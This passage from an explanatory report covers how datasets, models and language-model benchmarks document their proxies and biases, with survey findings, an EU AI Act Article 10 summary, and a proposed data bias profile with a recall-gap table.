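Researchers have proposed standard forms for much of this information. Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. A datasheet explains why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. It also states whether the data are a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, a similar form for trained models, in 2019. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), a card typically gives the model's purpose, training data, evaluation metrics, intended use, limitations and potential biases.

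Dataset developers often leave out the information that matters most for judging a proxy. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, against a checklist based largely on datasheets. Of these pages, 95% described tasks the data had already been used for, but only 39% explained the sampling, cleaning or labelling, and 2% named a use to avoid. The checklist has no field for why the label is a good measure of the target, so a page could get a perfect score without explaining this.

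The study first appeared in 2023, and documentation may have improved since then. Some of the missing details may be in research papers about the datasets, but people who download the data may never read those papers.

A repository's design seems to make a large difference to what gets disclosed. Licence terms appeared on every page from the two repositories with a standard field for them, OpenML and UCI, but on 48% of pages from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. A standard field for "what this label measures" might be similarly effective.

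Model cards cover a model's design more often than its limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses and a similar share covered bias and fairness, often superficially. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

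Coverage is probably worse among less popular models. Erfan and colleagues used a program to extract documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found that information on limitations and responsible use was often missing, but the program may have overlooked some limitations that developers mentioned in unexpected places.

These studies mostly record whether a card includes anything on a subject, which is only a proxy for whether it gives readers the information they need. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards by hand and found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and its model's performance. Developers may also avoid awkward subjects. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a qualitative study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented.

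### What language-model tests report

A test of reasoning or safety is also a proxy, because a score on a fixed set of questions stands in for a much broader ability. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced such tests at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most (78.2%) defined the ability the test was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the test measured the ability, and 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models.

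Many developers also chose questions for convenience, relying entirely on easily obtained data in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. This can introduce selection bias. For example, students take the AIME mathematics exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was only moderate (0.52 out of 1).

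The review ends with a checklist under eight headings:

| Recommendation | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition and say what it leaves out |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether unrelated skills, such as following a required format, affect the score |
| Use a representative dataset | Sample from the full range of tasks and check the quality of each item |
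| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say what came from earlier tests and compare the results |
| Prepare for contamination | Check whether models saw the questions in training, and keep some questions private |
| Use statistics | Report the sample size and uncertainty, and describe any human raters |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures reflect the ability or something else |
| Justify construct validity | Explain the choice of tasks and metrics, and discuss their limitations |

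The researchers suggest publishing the completed checklist with each new test and giving a reason for every skipped item. Much of the checklist would also suit a team that trains a model on review comments. For example, the team might find through an error analysis that most of the model's false alarms are on long changes.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Datasheets, model cards and this checklist are voluntary, but the European Union will make some similar work compulsory. Article 10 of its AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the way providers manage their training, validation and testing data must cover:

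- where the data came from, and how the provider collected, labelled and cleaned it
- the provider's assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent"
- biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them
- gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to address them

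The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose.

The duty to formulate assumptions comes closest to requiring a provider to distinguish its proxy from its target. A company that trains a hiring model on performance reviews would presumably have to record its assumption that the reviews reflect how well people work. Providers must also examine biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This could happen if the company hired only the applicants its model favoured, then trained the next version on their reviews.

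Article 10 covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A tool that flags code for a colleague to check would not normally belong to either group, but it might if an employer used it to rate programmers.

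As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The start was delayed partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated.

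Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The amending regulation also lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The permission covers systems that aren't high-risk too, but this provision doesn't require their developers to look for bias.

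### Data bias profiles

Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure bias. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, propose that developers publish a data bias profile, a short set of measurements that describes a dataset's biases. (Their "proxies" are features that reveal a protected characteristic, such as a first name that reveals gender.)

The researchers first used seven datasets to test which biases do the most damage. In one set of experiments, they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, much as a biased manager might underrate good employees. They then tested the models on unaltered data.

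The table shows the recall gap between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. A larger gap means the model misses a larger share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases than of the advantaged group's.

| Prediction and groups compared | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
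| Income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Re-offending, by ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Violent crime in an area, by ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons. Changing a fifth of the group's positive labels did so in four, and changing all of them did so in six. Wrong labels had the strongest effect where the other features revealed which group a person belonged to, because the model could then learn to treat that group differently.

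Ceccon and colleagues also report that when a fifth of the positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weaker, because leaving the group out reduced the gap by more than one standard deviation in only one comparison, income by marital status.

The researchers reduced the group's share of the data without selecting people by outcome, so their experiments don't show that selection bias is harmless. A filter that depends on the outcome, such as keeping only changes with comments, can do much more harm. The researchers also treated the original labels as correct, although some were probably already biased.

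The proposed profile has three measurements:

- **Representation:** the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share
- **Label bias:** how much better a model separates positive from negative cases for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged one
- **Group information:** how accurately a model can predict a person's group from the other features

None of the three measurements requires a separate set of unbiased labels, so the profile is much cheaper than an expert audit. In tests, each measurement generally rose when the researchers added the corresponding bias, but the label-bias measurement barely changed on the re-offending data.

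The profile has no threshold for acceptable bias, and it can't distinguish biased labels from real differences between groups. If a company compared newcomers with experienced programmers and found a large difference in the second measurement, it would have good reason to audit newcomers' code, but it wouldn't yet know whether reviewers had treated them unfairly.

### The limits of disclosure

Disclosing a proxy's bias doesn't remove it. The imaginary classifier misses half of all faults whether or not the company publishes the table. Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it, for example by choosing another tool or paying for better labels.

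Companies may also want to keep their data confidential, as Meta did when it altered the figures in its proxymate case studies. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold the data than to withhold a disclosure like the one above, which contains definitions and rates but no code or names. Some of the rates could still be commercially sensitive, since few companies want to publish a recall of 50%.

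The AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation for authorities and certification bodies, without requiring them to publish all of it. Article 13 separately requires providers to give organisations that use these systems instructions that include the systems' limitations.

Even a published caveat may not reach the people who need it. One team might release a dataset, another train a model on it and a third build the model into a code editor. The programmer who uses the editor sees only a warning beside a line of code and probably never reads the datasheet.

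The European Union's amended Act covers part of this chain. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Developers can make a caveat less likely to be overlooked by building it into the data and the product. Labelling the data "comment" and "no comment", rather than "suspicious" and "correct", makes later users less likely to mistake the labels for verdicts on the code. The code editor could also show the most important audit result beside each unflagged change. In the example, 60 of the 300 unflagged changes had a fault, so the editor could show that about one in five such changes is faulty.
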